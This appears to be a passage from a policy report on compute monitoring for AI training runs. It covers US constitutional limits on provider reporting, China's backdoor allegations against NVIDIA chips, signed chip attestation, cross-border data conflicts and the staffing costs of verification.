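An agreed total reveals the least, but it would hide a customer who had split a run among four accounts. A regulator could combine the designs by collecting totals routinely and requiring providers to keep detailed logs, which it could obtain with a warrant when a total looked wrong.

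### What the US Constitution would allow

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines how far a US law could go in requiring cloud providers to report on their customers. No court appears to have ruled on such a law, so the note's conclusions are predictions based on cases about other industries.

The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak, and companies have used it to challenge compulsory disclosures. Courts apply a lenient test, from the Supreme Court's 1985 Zauderer decision, if the information is purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide. Lu expects courts applying this test to uphold a rule that requires providers to report a customer's name, payment details and IP address, and the time and size of a training run. Providers already collect this information for their own purposes.

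Reports that require judgement are more vulnerable to legal challenge. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered models with capabilities that could help malicious hackers, so a provider would have had to assess a model it might not be able to see. Lu argues that such an assessment may no longer count as purely factual, in which case a court would apply a stricter test. A workload classifier's output probably falls between fact and judgement, because "this looks like a training run" is an inference from measurements.

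Lu's strongest objection is to a law that would make providers write tools to decrypt their customers' data. Courts have treated some computer code, including encryption software, as speech, and the new code would contradict the providers' public promises of privacy. The government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks a backdoor into every customer's data, built to find a few dangerous models, would probably fail that test. Other legal scholars reply that purely functional code isn't protected speech. The best-known dispute on this point ended in 2016, when the FBI got into a gunman's iPhone by other means before the courts had settled whether Apple had to help.

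The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies acting for their own reasons. A company that searches mainly to help the government can count as its agent, and the Amendment then applies to its searches too. Lu compares compute reporting with the reporting of child sexual abuse material, which companies must report if they find it. Because the law doesn't require them to look for it, several appeals courts have treated their scans as private searches. The 2024 proposal similarly required a report only when the provider knew about a foreign customer's training run. A law ordering providers to monitor every large job would be easier to challenge. This is awkward for regulators, because the TD Bank case suggests that a duty to report achieves little without a duty to look.

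Examining only certain kinds of records may solve part of this problem. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect the phone numbers a person dials, because the caller has voluntarily given them to the phone company. Lu expects billing records and usage logs to be unprotected too, but encrypted code and training data to remain protected. A duty to examine every large job would therefore be safer if it covered only billing records and usage logs.

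Automated flags also carry a legal risk, because two appeals courts have held that investigators went too far when they opened material that a company's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Two others have held the opposite. A cautious provider would have its staff review a flagged job before the government saw any of the underlying data.

Lu suggests that reporting by the chip could ease these difficulties, because the provider would no longer have to inspect anything. But it might create new ones. A government that collected the measurements itself couldn't argue that a private company had found them first. A chip maker forced to write reporting firmware could also try the compelled-speech argument, especially if it had publicly promised its customers not to build such features.

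### China's questions to NVIDIA

NVIDIA has made promises of this kind because of a dispute with China. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed to comply with US export limits. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying NVIDIA had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and, according to TRT World (2025), invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

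NVIDIA denied the allegation. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues that a built-in control would be a single point of failure that hackers could take over. Its example is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip. NVIDIA does accept optional monitoring software that customers control and knowingly agree to.

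NVIDIA first presented Fleet Intelligence as a service that customers would install themselves and that couldn't change a GPU's settings. The software still only reads data, but NVIDIA now makes foreign neoclouds use it. This weakens customer consent, which NVIDIA once used to distinguish acceptable monitoring from a backdoor.

The dispute hasn't ended Chinese demand for NVIDIA's chips. In January 2026, Beijing was reportedly preparing to let companies buy the more powerful H200 for commercial use, while barring the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises on security grounds. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) adds that Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000. Earlier that month, Beijing had reportedly told companies to pause their purchases, partly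 to protect Chinese chip makers. So security is probably not Beijing's only motive, and private buyers seem willing to accept some risk for a faster chip.

Other countries may react the same way. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that concern about built-in monitoring could lead buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe to look for other suppliers, even ones whose chips are no better. Transformer noted in 2025 that Huawei might benefit but was still far behind in quality and scale. Losing customers is therefore more plausible as a long-term risk than an immediate one.

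### Signed reports and remote control

Supporters of chip reporting reply that a signed report gives nobody control over the chip. When a chip responds to a request containing a nonce, it reveals its identity and perhaps a count of operations, but the request doesn't slow the chip down or switch it off.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* goes further and says that the act, which would require location checks on exported chips, "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. That would stop the government from using the act to demand one, but the clause alone wouldn't stop a manufacturer from adding one.

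Foreign buyers can't easily check what a chip can do. NVIDIA has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program that runs on each server, and customers can save a sample of its output to see what it collects. Neither reveals what the firmware inside the GPU can do, and an update could add a new command. Buyers also have some reason to worry about future rules, because the licensing schemes that O'Gara and colleagues describe could stop a chip from working, and Representative Foster wants to require operating licences for advanced GPUs.

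Leaving replies unencrypted would reduce the doubt, because the owner could read each one before forwarding it, and the signature would still prevent any alteration. But the provider would also see the count, which the encrypted version of direct reporting avoids.

Requests are harder to inspect, because a nonce looks random and could contain a hidden command. The owner could combine the regulator's nonce with a random number of its own and send the chip only a hash of the two. The owner would also send its number to the regulator, so the regulator could confirm the reply was fresh but could no longer choose exactly what the chip received. This wouldn't stop a shutdown feature set at the factory to act on a certain date.

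### Reporting on customers abroad

A provider with foreign customers may face conflicting legal demands from two governments. Under the 2024 US proposal, a report on a foreign customer would have included personal details. China's Data Security Law, one of the laws that the regulator invoked against NVIDIA, forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. EU data protection law also restricts transfers of personal data in response to orders from foreign authorities. The EU law could cover the name and email address of the engineer who rented the chips, though it wouldn't normally cover a count of operations.

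US constitutional law gives these customers little protection. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect a foreign citizen's property in Mexico from a search by American agents. Foreign customers would therefore depend mainly on their own governments to object.

Direct reporting wouldn't remove the conflict, because the data would still leave a country whose government might forbid the transfer, and the local data-centre operator would still have to let it through. A report would cause fewer problems if it contained no personal data, or if it went to the regulator of the country where the chips are, which could then share agreed totals with other governments. Allison and Triolo similarly propose that developers report to their own governments. This approach suits allies better than rivals, because the US government would have to trust whatever total China sent.

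### Who would do the work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which would run location checks on exported chips, is short of money and technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027. In July 2026, IAPS judged in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that even this wouldn't fully make up the shortfall. It concluded that the checks most viable now rely on existing technology and on private companies working alongside the bureau, without a large increase in government staff. Exporters could do some of the checking, and independent auditors could do more, but the bureau has no system for accrediting auditors.

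The equipment for direct location checks would cost little by comparison. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year:

- 100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year
- 500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

This is between 0.6 and 2.8 per cent of the bureau's requested budget. IAPS has also estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That estimate must be for a different design, since even 100 dedicated servers would cost more than $1 million in the first year. Renting ordinary cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration, might explain some of the difference.

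Staff could cost more than servers. Suppose a regulator checked a million chips every month and 1 per cent failed to respond. At 15 minutes each, those 10,000 cases would take 2,500 hours a month, or about 17 full-time employees. At three hours each, they would take about 200 employees. The cost of direct reporting therefore depends heavily on how many false alarms it produces and whether software can resolve them.

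CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found that pings detected smuggled chips more cost-effectively than physical inspections did. This doesn't show that direct reporting is a cheaper way to find training runs than using a provider's records, because a chip can be in the right place and still be running an undeclared job.

The provider route would need fewer public systems, since providers already keep most of the records, but the government would have to pay for skilled auditors or charge the industry for them. The direct route would need a registry, a verifier and people to investigate chips that didn't respond. The combined route would need all of these, as well as staff to resolve discrepancies between the two sets of records.

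A government without that capacity may end up relying on Fleet Intelligence, which would save public money but leave the checking to NVIDIA, which sells the chips. NVIDIA is appointing a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Which objections a shorter report would answer

If every route carried only a signed yes or no on whether a job had used more than 10^26 operations, most of the privacy objections would be much weaker, because there would be no store of detailed readings to steal, search or use for another purpose. Those objections are to the amount of data, so they apply just as much to a provider that uploads all its telemetry as to chips that report every minute.

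Even with a shorter report, the provider would still have a conflict of interest in the provider route, and a foreign buyer still couldn't inspect the closed firmware in the direct route. The combined route would have both problems, although each signature would provide some check on the other.

Two other objections apply whatever the route and however little data is reported. First, a question such as "Could this model help hackers?" can be answered in one word, but answering it requires the kind of judgement that Lu expects courts to examine closely. Second, a foreign government may object to any report sent to Washington, whoever signs it. Legislators could address both objections with a law that requires only facts and lets each country's regulator receive the reports from its own data centres.
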